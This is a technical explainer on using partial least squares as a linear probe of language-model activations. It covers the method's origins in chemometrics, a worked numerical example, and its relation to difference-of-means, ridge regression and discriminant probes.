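# Partial least squares as a linear probe of neural network activations

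## Linear probes, collinear activations and the origin of PLS

Partial least squares (PLS) is a method for predicting one quantity from many highly correlated measurements. Chemists adopted it in the 1980s to estimate things like the fat content of meat from the light it absorbs. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks now apply it to the thousands of numbers a language model computes while processing a text, to predict whether a concept is present in that text. The mathematics is well understood, but it is less settled how much we can conclude about the model from a good prediction.

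### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of d numbers for each token. This list is called an activation, and its entries are called coordinates. In a mid-sized model, d is often 4,096.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations carry information about truth. She writes 100 short statements, half of them true, runs each through the model, and records the activation at the final token of one chosen layer. Stacked as rows, the recordings form a matrix X with 100 rows and 4,096 columns. The labels, 1 for true and 0 for false, form a vector y. A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict y from X, with the network left unchanged. For a single activation x its prediction is

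ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_d x_d

and training the probe means choosing the coefficients b. Geometrically, the weighted sum measures how far an activation lies along one direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If the predictions hold up on statements that played no part in the training, then truth, or something that goes along with truth, is decodable from that layer.

Decoding a property from a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. The researcher fits the probe outside the network, and later layers may not use the direction it finds. Engine noise, for example, predicts a car's speed quite well, but fitting a better muffler does not slow the car down. The probe may also detect something that only correlates with truth. If the false statements happen to mention rarer place names, a probe for rare names will score well as a probe for truth.

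### Too many coordinates, too few labels

The researcher first needs a probe that works on new statements, which is difficult with so few training statements. Fitting their labels exactly means solving 100 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If the 100 activations are linearly independent, there are infinitely many solutions, because adding any vector orthogonal to all 100 activations to a solution leaves the predictions on the training statements unchanged. Such vectors form a space of 3,996 dimensions. An exact fit would exist even if the labels were random, so a perfect score on the training statements is no evidence that the probe will work on new ones.

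The coordinates are also collinear, meaning that some of them can be predicted from others. With 100 examples this is unavoidable, because at most 100 of the 4,096 columns can be linearly independent. The network also varies its coordinates together, which adds further correlations. Collinearity can make predictions on new examples unreliable. If two coordinates are nearly equal in every training example, the coefficient pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (50, −49) give nearly the same predictions on the training data. For a new example with values 1.0 and 0.9, however, they give 1.0, 0.9 and 5.9.

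Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that minimize squared error on the training data. Collinearity increases the variance of these coefficients, even when there are more examples than coordinates. If two predictors have correlation r, the variance of each one's coefficient is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, or about 50 times at r = 0.99.

Overfitting means doing well on the data used for fitting and badly on other data. To guard against it, researchers usually split their data into training data, from which the method chooses its coefficients, and test data, which they use only to score the result. When labels are too scarce to set many aside, cross-validation makes better use of them. The researcher divides the examples into groups, fits the probe on all groups but one, predicts the labels of the group left out, and repeats until each group has been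 left out once.

Two scores recur in this field. For a numeric label, R² compares the probe's squared errors with those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and guessing the average gives an R² of 0. R² can be negative on new data. The common score for a yes-or-no label is AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

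Wold, Ruhe and colleagues (1984), in *The Collinearity Problem in Linear Regression*, used eight descriptors of chemical structure to predict how strongly each of 15 related compounds stimulates a receptor. Ordinary least squares had a squared error of 0.61 on the data it was fitted to and 3.16 under cross-validation with three groups. PLS with two components, which are directions it constructs to replace the original variables, had a higher fitting error of 1.06 but a lower cross-validated error of 2.06. In terms of R², least squares fell from about 0.96 to 0.77, and PLS from about 0.92 to 0.85. The sample is small, and ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, had a cross-validated error of 2.11, so the example is better evidence against ordinary least squares than for PLS in particular.

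### How chemists met the same problem

Chemists using near-infrared spectroscopy were routinely in this position. The instrument shines light from just beyond the visible range on a sample and records how much it absorbs at each wavelength. The absorption bands are broad, so neighbouring wavelengths give nearly the same reading. Labels are scarce because each one requires a laboratory analysis. In *The last furlong (4). Multi-variable regression*, Davies recalls starting in 1980 with a 19-filter instrument and a program that could handle only 12 variables. Two years later, Davies's institute bought a machine that measured every 2 nanometres from 1,100 to 2,500, giving 700 variables.

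The first remedy was to discard most of the wavelengths. Davies and a collaborator, Tom Fearn, looked for the best pair, but 700 wavelengths make 244,650 pairs, too many for the small computer that ran the spectrometer. They searched a coarse grid first and then the promising regions, which took about 20 hours of processing. According to Davies, it was easy in those years to get results that looked useful but very hard to find stable ones.

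The other remedy was to keep all the wavelengths and compress them. Principal components regression (PCR) replaces the 700 readings with perhaps 20 new variables, the directions along which the spectra vary most, and regresses on those. PCR chooses the directions from the variance of the spectra alone, while PLS also uses their relation to the quantity of interest.

The idea behind PLS came from outside chemistry. Herman Wold, who worked on econometric models at Uppsala University in Sweden, developed its ancestors in the mid-1960s. He broke hard estimation problems into chains of small least-squares regressions. Each regression solved for some of the unknowns while holding the rest fixed, hence "partial". According to *Commented Timeline*, a chapter in a history of PLS methods, the earliest of these algorithms computed principal components. During the 1970s Wold adapted the approach for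 social science, where a block of observed indicators reflects an unobserved quantity and prior knowledge is limited. Along the way, the name was shortened from "nonlinear iterative partial least squares" to PLS.

Svante Wold, a chemist at Umeå University, tried his father Herman's method on chemical data at Herman's suggestion. The method needed changes, and the version he developed with Harald Martens, PLS regression, is the one that matters for probes. The founding paper is *The multivariate calibration problem in chemistry solved by the PLS method* (Wold, Martens and Wold, 1983). In *Reliable and relevant modelling of real world data*, Martens (2001) describes years of frustration with the modelling cultures of traditional chemistry and traditional statistics, both of which he found over-ambitious and oversimplified.

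According to *Introduction to multivariate calibration in analytical chemistry*, many Scandinavian chemists came to use PLS for almost every regression problem, while a classic textbook of the field left it out. Davies reports in *Uncertainty testing in PLS regression* that statisticians were slow to accept PLS, which irritated Martens for many years.

### The Tecator meat spectra

A data set from this tradition, now a standard test case, shows the difficulty clearly. An analyser from the Swedish company Tecator passed near-infrared light through 215 samples of finely chopped meat and recorded the absorbance at 100 wavelengths between 850 and 1,050 nanometres. Chemists separately measured the water, fat and protein in each sample. The task is to predict the fat from the spectrum, because laboratory analysis is slow and, according to *Meat spectrometry to determine fat content*, a help page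 in the statistics package faraway, the absorbances are easier to obtain.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, put all the wavelengths on a common scale and found that the first principal component carries 98.6% of the variance, so the hundred columns of data are nearly identical on that scale. Yet the notes that accompany the data, in OpenML's *tecator* (2014), recommend the first 13 or so principal components for predicting fat, even though those after the first share at most 1.4% of the variance on the common scale. Much of what separates fatty meat from lean must therefore lie in slight differences of shape between nearly identical curves, and the variance in a direction is a poor guide to its usefulness. The same holds for activations, where a concept of interest may account for very little of the variation between texts.

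The notes also report that a linear model with ten inputs predicted fat percentage with a root-mean-square error of 2.78 points, compared with 0.36 for the best neural network. The spectra held information that the linear model could not extract, so a linear probe's poor performance does not prove that the information is absent.

The data are already split into 129 samples for training, 43 for monitoring the fit and 43 for the final test. The monitoring samples are there because anyone who tries twenty settings and reports the best score has picked partly by luck, so that score overstates how well the method works. This problem affects both cross-validation and test data, and OpenML's notes warn against choosing among many trained models by their performance on the test samples. A further 25 samples contain more fat or more protein than the rest and serve to test extrapolation. A probe trained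 on tidy one-line statements and then applied to long conversations is also extrapolating, so its ordinary test score gives little idea of how well it will do.

### From spectra to language

Researchers applied PLS to word vectors before they applied it to language models. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word, learned from the words that appear near it in large collections of text. In 2015 Făgărășan and colleagues used PLS to predict, from a word's vector, the properties that human volunteers list for the thing the word names, such as "has wings" or "is a bird". Derby, Miller and Devereux (2019), in *Feature2Vec*, refitted that approach as a baseline for their own method, using vectors of 300 coordinates and 400 training words. With 50 components, PLS recovered 49.5% of the listed properties for training words and 31.7% for 141 new words. With 120 components, it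 recovered 68.7% for training words but only 33.0% for new ones, so nearly all of the gain from the extra 70 components was overfitting. In 2024 researchers used PLS to read numeric facts, such as the year of a person's birth, from the activations of language models.

The analogy with spectra is limited because wavelengths have a known physical meaning that activation coordinates lack. Fat and water absorb at known wavelengths, and when Davies had to choose 12 of 19 filters, Davies chose those where the substance under study was known to absorb. A chemist can use the same knowledge to notice when a fitted model relies on the wrong band, but nobody can look up what a given activation coordinate should respond to. Many concepts are also spread over a large number of coordinates and share them with other concepts, so a single coordinate can change for many reasons.

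The degree of collinearity also differs. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki measured it by stable rank, the total variance divided by the variance along the first principal component. The Tecator spectra have a stable rank of 1.014. A sample of 40 word vectors with 300 coordinates has a stable rank of 17.1, not far below the 22.0 of a same-sized table of random numbers. For word vectors, the shortage of examples therefore seems to be a bigger problem than collinearity. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki did not run probes on deep networks, and neither figure can replace a measurement on the layer a researcher wants to probe.

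The largest difference is what people want from the result. A meat plant only needs its analyser to predict the fat in new samples. Interpretability researchers usually hope to learn something about the model, and their trust in a PLS probe depends on the answers to three questions, each of which needs separate evidence.

1. Does the component predict the concept on new data? R² or AUC on untouched test data answers this, at least for data of the same kind.
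2. Can its direction be read as the concept? A high score cannot establish this. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki are explicit that their significance tests concern predictive content and do not identify the concept behind a direction. The truth probe that had picked up on rare place names would pass such a test comfortably. Better evidence would be finding the same direction again in new data, with the place names balanced between true and false statements.
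3. Does the model use the direction? For this the researcher has to intervene: shift the activation along the direction, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the output changes as the concept would lead one to expect.

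## How PLS builds its components

PLS compresses the d coordinates of an activation into K components and regresses the label on them. It builds the components one at a time. For each one, it finds the direction along which the activations covary most with the label, measures how far each example lies along it, and subtracts the part of the activations that the component accounts for. It then repeats these steps on the remainder. Chemists call the version for a single label PLS1. The steps below follow its NIPALS form, short for nonlinear iterative partial least squares, Herman Wold's original name for the method.

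### The first direction

The first step is to centre the data, which means subtracting each column's average from that column of X, and the average label from y. After centring, the covariance between a coordinate and the label is the sum of their products over all the examples, divided by a constant. The vector X′y holds these sums, one for each coordinate (X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped). PLS scales this vector to length 1 and uses it as its first direction:

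w = X′y / ‖X′y‖

A coordinate that tends to be high when the label is high gets a large positive weight, and one unrelated to the label gets a weight near zero. Apart from a scaling factor shared by all the weights, each weight depends only on its own coordinate and the label, so collinearity does little harm at this step. Two nearly equal coordinates get nearly equal weights, whereas least squares might give them weights of 50 and −49.

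One-component PLS is simple enough that people can construct it by other methods. The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro built an index of political slant from the speeches of 529 members of the US Congress. They counted how often each member used each of 1,000 phrases, then added up the frequencies, weighting each phrase by its correlation with a measure of partisanship, such as George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's constituency. Taddy (2010) showed in *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis* that this index is equivalent to the first component of PLS.

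PLS chooses the direction w of length 1 whose scores, t = Xw, have the highest covariance with the label y. This covariance is w′X′y divided by a constant. Since w′X′y is the dot product of w with the fixed vector X′y, it is largest when w points in the same direction as X′y.

High covariance is not the same as high correlation, because

cov(t, y) = corr(t, y) × sd(t) × sd(y)

where sd is the standard deviation. The last factor is the same for every direction, so PLS maximises the product of the first two. It may prefer a direction that correlates only moderately with the label to one that correlates perfectly, if the activations spread out much more along the former. This preference for high-variance directions explains much of how PLS behaves as a probe.

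### The steps in order

The whole algorithm needs only multiplication, division and subtraction.

1. Centre the columns of X and the label y.
2. Compute the weights, w = X′y, and divide them by their length.
3. Compute the scores, t = Xw.
4. Regress the label on the scores. The slope is q = t′y / t′t.
5. Compute the loadings, p = X′t / t′t.
6. Deflate the activations by replacing X with X − tp′.
7. Go back to step 2 with the deflated X, and stop after K components.

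Weights and loadings are both lists of d numbers and are easy to confuse. The weights are used to compute a score from the coordinates. Each loading is the slope from regressing one coordinate on the scores, so it describes how that coordinate changes with the score. A coordinate with zero weight can still have a large loading if it is correlated with the coordinates used to compute the score.

Deflation replaces every column of X with the residuals of that regression. The residuals are uncorrelated with t, so any score that PLS later computes from them is uncorrelated with t too. This has two useful consequences. Adding a component leaves the slopes of the earlier ones unchanged, and on the training data each component makes its own separate contribution to R²:

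R² = Σ (tₖ′y)² / (tₖ′tₖ × y′y)

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki use this sum to report how much each component explains. The sum does not hold exactly on new data, where the scores may be correlated.

Published versions of the algorithm differ in small ways. Takane and Loisel, in *On the PLS algorithm for multiple regression (PLS1)*, scale each score vector to length 1 and leave the label y unchanged. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki don't rescale the scores, and they also subtract from y what each component predicts. Both versions give the same directions because the deflated columns of X are uncorrelated with all earlier scores, so subtracting a multiple of those scores from y does not change X′y.

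### Four examples worked by hand

Suppose four statements have truth labels y = (−1, −1, 1, 1). They also differ in a property unrelated to truth, such as whether their topic is geography, with values z = (−1, 1, −1, 1). The network has two coordinates. The first, a = y + 2z, mixes truth with twice as much topic, and the second, b = 2z, carries only topic. Every column averages zero, so centring changes nothing.

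| Example | y | z | a | b | t₁ | Prediction, K = 1 | b after deflation | t₂ | Prediction, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

To find the weights, PLS multiplies each coordinate's values by the labels and sums the products. Coordinate a gives 3 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 4, and b gives 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 0. So X′y = (4, 0), and dividing it by its length gives w₁ = (1, 0). The scores t₁ are therefore the values of a.

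The sum of squares of t₁ is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, so the slope is q₁ = 4/20 = 0.2. The predictions 0.2a are −0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.6. The predictions for examples 2 and 3 have the wrong sign. The squared errors add up to 3.2, compared with 4 for guessing the average, so R² = 1 − 3.2/4 = 0.2.

Of two directions, PLS prefers the one whose scores have the larger product of standard deviation and correlation with the label. It therefore chooses a over (1, −1)/√2, even though the scores along (1, −1)/√2 are proportional to a − b = y and so correlate perfectly with the label. Those scores have a standard deviation of only 0.71, so their product is 0.71. The scores along a have a correlation of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 2.24, which gives a product of 1.00.

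The next step is to compute the loadings. The loading of a is 20/20 = 1. The products of b with t₁ are 6, 2, 2 and 6, which sum to 16, so the loading of b is 16/20 = 0.8 and p₁ = (1, 0.8). Coordinate b has no weight in the first component, but it correlates strongly with the component's scores because both contain the topic.

Deflation subtracts 1 × t₁ from a, which leaves nothing, and 0.8 × t₁ from b, which leaves 0.4, 1.2, −1.2 and −0.4. The original b had no covariance with the label, but this remainder does: its products with y are −0.4, −1.2, −1.2 and −0.4, which add up to −3.2. The algebra shows where the covariance comes from:

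b − 0.8a = 2z − 0.8(y + 2z) = 0.4z − 0.8y

Subtracting a multiple of a from b added the label to b with a negative sign. The second weight vector is therefore w₂ = (0, −1), with all its weight on a coordinate that contains no information about truth by itself.

The second scores t₂ are the deflated b with its sign reversed. Their sum of squares and their sum of products with y are both 3.2, so q₂ = 1. This component adds 3.2²/(3.2 × 4) = 0.8 to R², bringing the total to 1. The first component contributes 0.2a = 0.2y + 0.4z to the prediction and the second contributes 0.8y − 0.4z, so the topic terms cancel and the prediction is exactly y.

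With one component, the probe in this example puts half the statements on the wrong side of zero, but its AUC is 0.75 because it correctly orders three of the four pairs of a true and a false statement. A probe can therefore rank examples moderately well even when its R² is low and its accuracy at a threshold of zero is no better than guessing.

### From components to a single direction

In practice, a researcher wants one coefficient for each original coordinate, so that she can apply the probe to a new activation with a single weighted sum. Let W be the matrix with the weight vectors as its columns, P the matrix with the loadings as its columns, and q the list of slopes. The coefficients are

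β = W(P′W)⁻¹q

The factor (P′W)⁻¹ is necessary because every weight vector after the first applies to deflated activations, and a new activation has not been deflated. One could deflate it step by step, computing its first score, subtracting that score times p₁, and then applying w₂. Multiplying W by (P′W)⁻¹ builds the deflation into the weights in advance, so they can be applied directly to the new activation.

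In the example, the second loadings are p₂ = (0, −1), and the matrices, written row by row, are

W = [1, 0; 0, −1]

P′W = [1, −0.8; 0, 1]

(P′W)⁻¹ = [1, 0.8; 0, 1]

W(P′W)⁻¹ = [1, 0.8; 0, −1]

The columns of the last matrix convert the original coordinates into scores. The first column is (1, 0), as before. The second is (0.8, −1), so t₂ = 0.8a − b, which matches the table. Multiplying the matrix by q = (0.2, 1) gives β = (1, −1), so the final readout is a − b.

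Without the correction, the coefficient vector would be Wq = (0.2, −1). Its predictions would be 1.4, −1.8, 1.8 and −1.4, which have the wrong sign for the first and fourth examples.

In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, *PLSRegression* stores W as x_weights_, P as x_loadings_, W(P′W)⁻¹ as x_rotations_ and the final coefficients as coef_. The second column of x_rotations_ is the direction in the original activations that produces the second component's scores. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) fits PLS to activations with this software and describes the scores as T = XW. With more than one component, that formula is generally correct only if W stands for the rotations. In the four-example case, using the plain weights would give −b as the second score, which has no covariance with the label.

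If the data were not centred, the prediction for a new activation x is the average training label plus the coefficients applied to the difference between x and the average training activation.

### The space that K components span

The step-by-step description makes PLS easy to compute but hard to analyse, as *Estimation of projection operators with Gaussian noise* (2026) remarks. A more compact description came from Helland (1988), in *On the structure of partial least squares regression*, who proved that the two algorithms then in the literature were equivalent and derived an explicit formula for their predictions. In this description, the first K weight vectors span the same space as

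X′y, (X′X)X′y, (X′X)²X′y, …, (X′X)ᴷ⁻¹X′y

Mathematicians call this the Krylov space generated by X′X and X′y. Vectors span a space if every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them.

The first vector in the list is the original PLS direction. Each later vector is the previous one multiplied by X′X, which for centred data is a constant times the covariance matrix of the activations. This multiplication computes every example's score along the direction, then how strongly each coordinate covaries with those scores. The resulting d numbers are the new direction. Each multiplication pulls the direction further towards those along which the activations vary most.

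The loadings come from the same calculation. In the example, X′X, the unscaled covariance matrix, has rows (20, 16) and (16, 16). Multiplying it by w₁ = (1, 0) gives (20, 16), and dividing by t₁′t₁ = 20 gives p₁ = (1, 0.8). Takane and Loisel show that the second weight vector is proportional to w₁ − p₁, the difference between the first weight vector and its rescaled product with X′X. Here that difference is (0, −0.8), which becomes (0, −1) when scaled to length 1.

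If all the coordinates had the same variance and were uncorrelated, the difference w₁ − p₁ would be zero and PLS would stop after one component. Later components exist because the activations vary more in some directions than in others.

Takane and Loisel prove that PLS does ordinary least squares within the Krylov space, meaning that its coefficients give the smallest squared error on the training data of any in that space. With one component, the coefficients in the example must be a multiple of (1, 0), and the best multiple is 0.2. With two, the space is the whole plane, so PLS finds the least-squares solution (1, −1). PLS always reaches a least-squares solution once K equals the rank of X, the number of linearly independent columns. For 100 statements and 4,096 coordinates, that takes at most 99 components, because centring lowers the maximum rank by one. PLS will then typically fit the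 training labels exactly. Keeping K small protects against this, and scikit-learn's user guide to these methods, *Cross decomposition*, describes the number of components as the control for how strongly PLS is regularised.

PLS often comes close to the least-squares solution much sooner. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki built an artificial label from known directions in 4,000 word vectors, each with 300 coordinates. They then compared the direction of the PLS coefficients with that of a slightly stabilised least-squares fit, where a similarity of 1 means the directions match. The similarity was about 0.69 with one component and at least 0.98 with ten, whether the signal was weak or strong. Getting close to least squares is a sensible aim with 4,000 examples, but it is mostly a danger with 100.

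The Krylov space depends on the labels as well as the activations. *Estimation of projection operators with Gaussian noise* points out that the space is therefore random. A few wrong labels or a different sample of statements would change the directions PLS regresses on as well as the slopes.

The same sequence of spaces appears in the conjugate gradient method, a standard way of solving large systems of linear equations by improving an estimate step by step. When the method is applied to the least-squares equations X′Xb = X′y, starting from coefficients of zero, its solution after K steps is the PLS solution with K components. Fitting a probe with K components is therefore equivalent to stopping the solver after K steps. Wold and colleagues pointed out the equivalence between the two methods in 1984, but according to Takane and Loisel, critics long regarded PLS as somewhat ad hoc, and it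 took later work to show that Herman Wold had in effect reinvented one of the best available solvers in a different field.

It also means that PLS needs little computation. Wold and colleagues note that each new component takes only two matrix-vector multiplications and doesn't require computing X′X. For 4,096 coordinates, X′X would have almost 17 million entries, whereas the activations of 100 statements have about 410,000.

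### Scaling the columns

Before fitting PLS, a researcher must choose whether to divide each activation coordinate by its standard deviation. Without this step, a coordinate's weight in the first component is proportional to its correlation with the label times its standard deviation. If two coordinates correlate equally with the label but one has ten times the standard deviation, it gets ten times the weight. With standardised coordinates, the weights in the first component are proportional to the correlations alone, so standardising can change the direction PLS finds.

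Wold and colleagues recommended standardising when nothing is known about the relative importance of the variables. They quote the statisticians Draper and van Nostrand, who observed that it at least "forces everyone to do the same calculations". This argument is modest, and it is weaker for activations than for the chemical descriptors Wold and colleagues had in mind, which had different units, so a column's scale depended partly on the choice of units. Activation coordinates all come from one layer, and differences in their variance may reflect something about the network.

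By default, scikit-learn standardises both X and y. A reply to *How can I suppress the automatic mean-centering in PLSRegression* (suotc, 2025), a question on the library's mailing list, points out that users can switch off the scaling but not the centring. With scaling on, the weights and rotations refer to the standardised coordinates. Expressing a direction in terms of the original activations requires dividing each entry of its rotation vector by the standard deviation of the corresponding column. This step is easy to forget when adding the direction to the activations of a running model. Two papers that both report "the first PLS direction" of a layer may therefore have computed different things.

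### Yes-or-no labels

PLS is a regression method, but many concepts that interest researchers are either present or absent. Researchers usually handle this by coding the classes as numbers and running PLS as before, which chemists call partial least squares discriminant analysis, or PLS-DA. For example, *Detection and Quantification of Alprazolam Added to Long Drinks* uses infrared spectra to detect a sedative in drinks, with spiked drinks labeled 1 and pure drinks labeled 0.

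Coding the classes as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 does not change the directions. Centring removes the offset between the two codings, and the remaining factor of two cancels when PLS scales the weights to length 1. Only the slopes and the units of the prediction change.

The predictions are real numbers that can fall below 0 or above 1, so they are not probabilities, and turning them into decisions requires a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is natural when the classes are equally large but can mislead when they are not. If 10 of 100 training statements are positive, the fitted predictions average 0.1, and a weak probe's predictions may all stay below 0.5 even if it ranks the positives near the top. AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking.

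Some versions of PLS-DA add a second stage. *Comparing Machine Learning and PLSDA Algorithms for Durian Pulp Classification* describes one that passes the component scores to linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, which draws the boundary between classes. The name PLS-DA therefore does not fully specify how a study turned its scores into classes.

A single column of numbers would impose an order on three or more classes. Giving each class its own column avoids this, as *Chemometric Methods for Spectroscopy-Based Pharmaceutical Analysis* explains. With three classes, a sample from the second has the label (0, 1, 0). The labels then form a matrix Y, which requires a version of PLS that can handle several outcomes.

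### Several outcomes at once

PLS2 is the version for several outcomes. Each outcome has its own vector X′y, so PLS2 chooses two weight vectors together. The first, w, combines the activation coordinates into a score, and the second, v, combines the outcomes into another. Among vectors of length 1, PLS2 chooses the pair whose scores have the greatest covariance. These are the first left and right singular vectors of X′Y, which can be found with a standard matrix calculation.

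NIPALS finds each component iteratively. It starts with a provisional combination of the outcomes and finds the activation weights whose scores covary most with it. It then uses those scores to update the combination, and repeats both steps until the weights converge. Scikit-learn allows up to 500 iterations per component by default. With a single outcome, there is nothing to combine, so the weights can be computed without iteration and the algorithm reduces to PLS1.

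PLS2 builds one set of components for all the outcomes, although each outcome has its own slopes on them. To read a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activations, a researcher could fit PLS1 twice and get separate components for each, as Heinzerling and Inui did for these and other numeric properties, or fit PLS2 once and get one set for both. Sharing components makes sense if the outcomes depend on the same directions, but otherwise PLS2 may need more components to predict each outcome as well as PLS1 does. The components also depend on the outcomes' units. A city's population in persons varies far more than its latitude in degrees, so without standardising, population would almost entirely determine the components.

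Scikit-learn's closely related PLSCanonical deflates the outcomes using their own scores and allows at most as many components as there are outcomes. With a single concept, it stops after one component, which would give an R² of 0.2 in the four-example problem.

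## How PLS relates to other linear probes

In the four-statement example, the first PLS direction, (1, 0), is also the direction from the average activation of the false statements to that of the true ones. For any yes-or-no concept, PLS moves from this difference of means to the least-squares solution as K increases. Ridge regression, discriminant analysis and logistic regression cover much of the same range of probes by other methods.

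### One component is the difference of means

The difference-of-means probe scores a new activation by its dot product with μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation of the n₁ positive examples and μ₀ is the average activation of the n₀ negative ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) called it the mass-mean probe and used it to look for a direction that separates true from false statements.

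To see that PLS finds the same direction, code the labels as 1 and 0. The average label is n₁/n, so centring turns each positive label into n₀/n and each negative label into −n₁/n. The PLS sums are then

X′y = n₁μ₁ × n₀/n − n₀μ₀ × n₁/n = (n₁n₀/n)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Scaling to length 1 removes the factor n₁n₀/n, so only the difference of means remains. In the example, the true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones average (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0), which points along w₁. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) rely on this identity in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, a paper on probes for hallucinated answers, and credit it to a 2003 paper by Barker and Rayens.

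The two probes rank all examples identically, so they have the same AUC on any data. An experiment that reports both without scaling the columns is reporting the same method twice, except that the thresholds can differ. When the classes are equally large, a PLS prediction of 0.5 lies halfway between the two class averages, so PLS assigns each example to the class with the nearer average.

*Partial least squares discriminant analysis* (2018), a paper on classifying hyperspectral images, notes that PLS-DA sometimes matches assignment to the nearest class average and sometimes matches linear discriminant analysis. The number of components explains this. With two equally large classes and more examples than coordinates, PLS-DA matches nearest-average assignment when it uses one component and linear discriminant analysis when it uses all of them.

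### What scaling changes

The identity holds only if the columns keep their original scale, and scikit-learn standardises them by default. Let Δⱼ be the difference between the class means in coordinate j, and sⱼ that coordinate's standard deviation. Standardising divides Δⱼ by sⱼ. Converting the resulting weight back to raw activations divides by sⱼ again, so the probe's coefficient for coordinate j is proportional to

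Δⱼ / sⱼ²

Suppose two coordinates have the same difference in class means, Δⱼ, but the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 10. The difference-of-means probe gives them equal weight. One-component PLS in scikit-learn, with default settings, gives the first coordinate 100 times the weight of the second.

Diagonal linear discriminant analysis uses almost the same formula as standardised PLS, but divides by the variance within the classes instead of the total variance. Some statisticians call it the independence rule, because it ignores correlations between coordinates. The total variance equals the within-class variance plus (n₁n₀/n²)Δⱼ². If the classes are equal in size and their means on a coordinate are one within-class standard deviation apart, the total variance is 1.25 times the within-class variance, so standardised PLS gives that coordinate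 0.8 times the weight that the diagonal method does. If the means are 0.2 standard deviations apart, the weights differ by only 1%. The two methods therefore nearly agree unless a single coordinate separates the classes well.

Whitening goes further than standardising by transforming the activations so that all directions have the same variance and no two are correlated. As the previous section showed, PLS then reaches the least-squares solution in one component and stops. Whitening is risky with few examples because it also magnifies directions that contain little but noise. When Lee and colleagues whitened activations before logistic regression, the AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.790.

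### Ridge regression and the path to least squares

Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Its solution is

b = (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′y

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, X′X hardly matters and b is approximately X′y/λ, which has the direction of the first PLS component. The coefficients are tiny and every prediction stays close to the average label, but the ranking of the examples is that of the difference-of-means probe. As λ falls to zero, ridge regression approaches least squares.

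In the four-statement example, a penalty of 2,000 gives coordinate b a coefficient −0.008 times that of a, so the direction is almost (1, 0). With a penalty of 20, the coefficients of a and b are 0.122 and −0.054, so the direction is partway to the least-squares direction, (1, −1).

When there are more coordinates than training examples, least squares has many solutions. PLS with all its components gives the one with the shortest coefficient vector, as Krämer shows in *On the shrinkage behavior of partial least squares regression*. This is because every PLS weight vector is a weighted sum of the centred training activations, so the coefficient vector has no part orthogonal to all of them, which would add length without changing the fit. Ridge regression approaches the same solution as its penalty goes to zero.

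This solution can look impressive on a plot. *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (Jung, 2016) applied its multiclass counterpart to the activity of 2,530 genes in 56 lung cancer patients, and all the patients with the same subtype landed on a single point. The same thing would generally happen if the subtype labels were assigned at random.

A practical advantage of K over λ is that it has no units. Multiplying all activations by 1,000 leaves the PLS direction unchanged, whereas a ridge penalty would have to be a million times larger to have the same effect. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the average within-class variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. A penalty of 10 would constrain the probe very strongly in the first model and hardly at all in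 the second, so they express λ as a multiple of that average variance. The advantage of λ is that it can be adjusted continuously, while K must be a whole number.

Continuum regression, which Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990, puts least squares, PLS and PCR on one scale. Each component's direction w has length 1 and maximises

(w′X′y)² × (w′X′Xw)^(γ − 1)

The first factor measures covariance with the label, and the second measures the variance of the scores. At γ = 0 the product is proportional to the squared correlation, which gives least squares. At γ = 1 the variance term disappears, leaving PLS. As γ grows, variance dominates and the method approaches PCR. *Functional continuum regression* (2019) presents the same scale with a different parameter.

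Jung shows that for two classes, every first direction between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is also a ridge solution for some penalty. In his real-data examples, cross-validation chose values of γ between 0.2 and 2.19, some below and some above γ = 1, which gives the difference of means. Cross-validation on labelled data can therefore select a direction with more variance than the one PLS would pick.

### How each method shrinks the principal directions

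The methods differ in how they treat directions with high and low variance. Take the principal directions of the activations and let vᵢ be the sum of squared scores along the i-th one. Least squares assigns each direction a coefficient, which the other methods multiply by a factor fᵢ:

PCR: fᵢ = 1 for the directions it keeps, and 0 for the rest

Ridge: fᵢ = vᵢ / (vᵢ + λ)

PLS: fᵢ = 1 − (1 − vᵢ/θ₁)(1 − vᵢ/θ₂) … (1 − vᵢ/θ_K)

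The numbers θ₁ to θ_K are the eigenvalues of W′X′XW, where W holds the weight vectors. They measure how much the activations vary within the space that PLS selects. The labels help determine W, so the PLS factors depend on them, whereas the ridge and PCR factors depend only on the activations and the chosen penalty or number of components.

The four-statement example has two principal directions, with v₁ = 34.1 and v₂ = 1.9. The high-variance direction mostly encodes topic, and the low-variance direction contains most of the information about truth. With one component, θ₁ is the sum of squares of t₁, which was 20.

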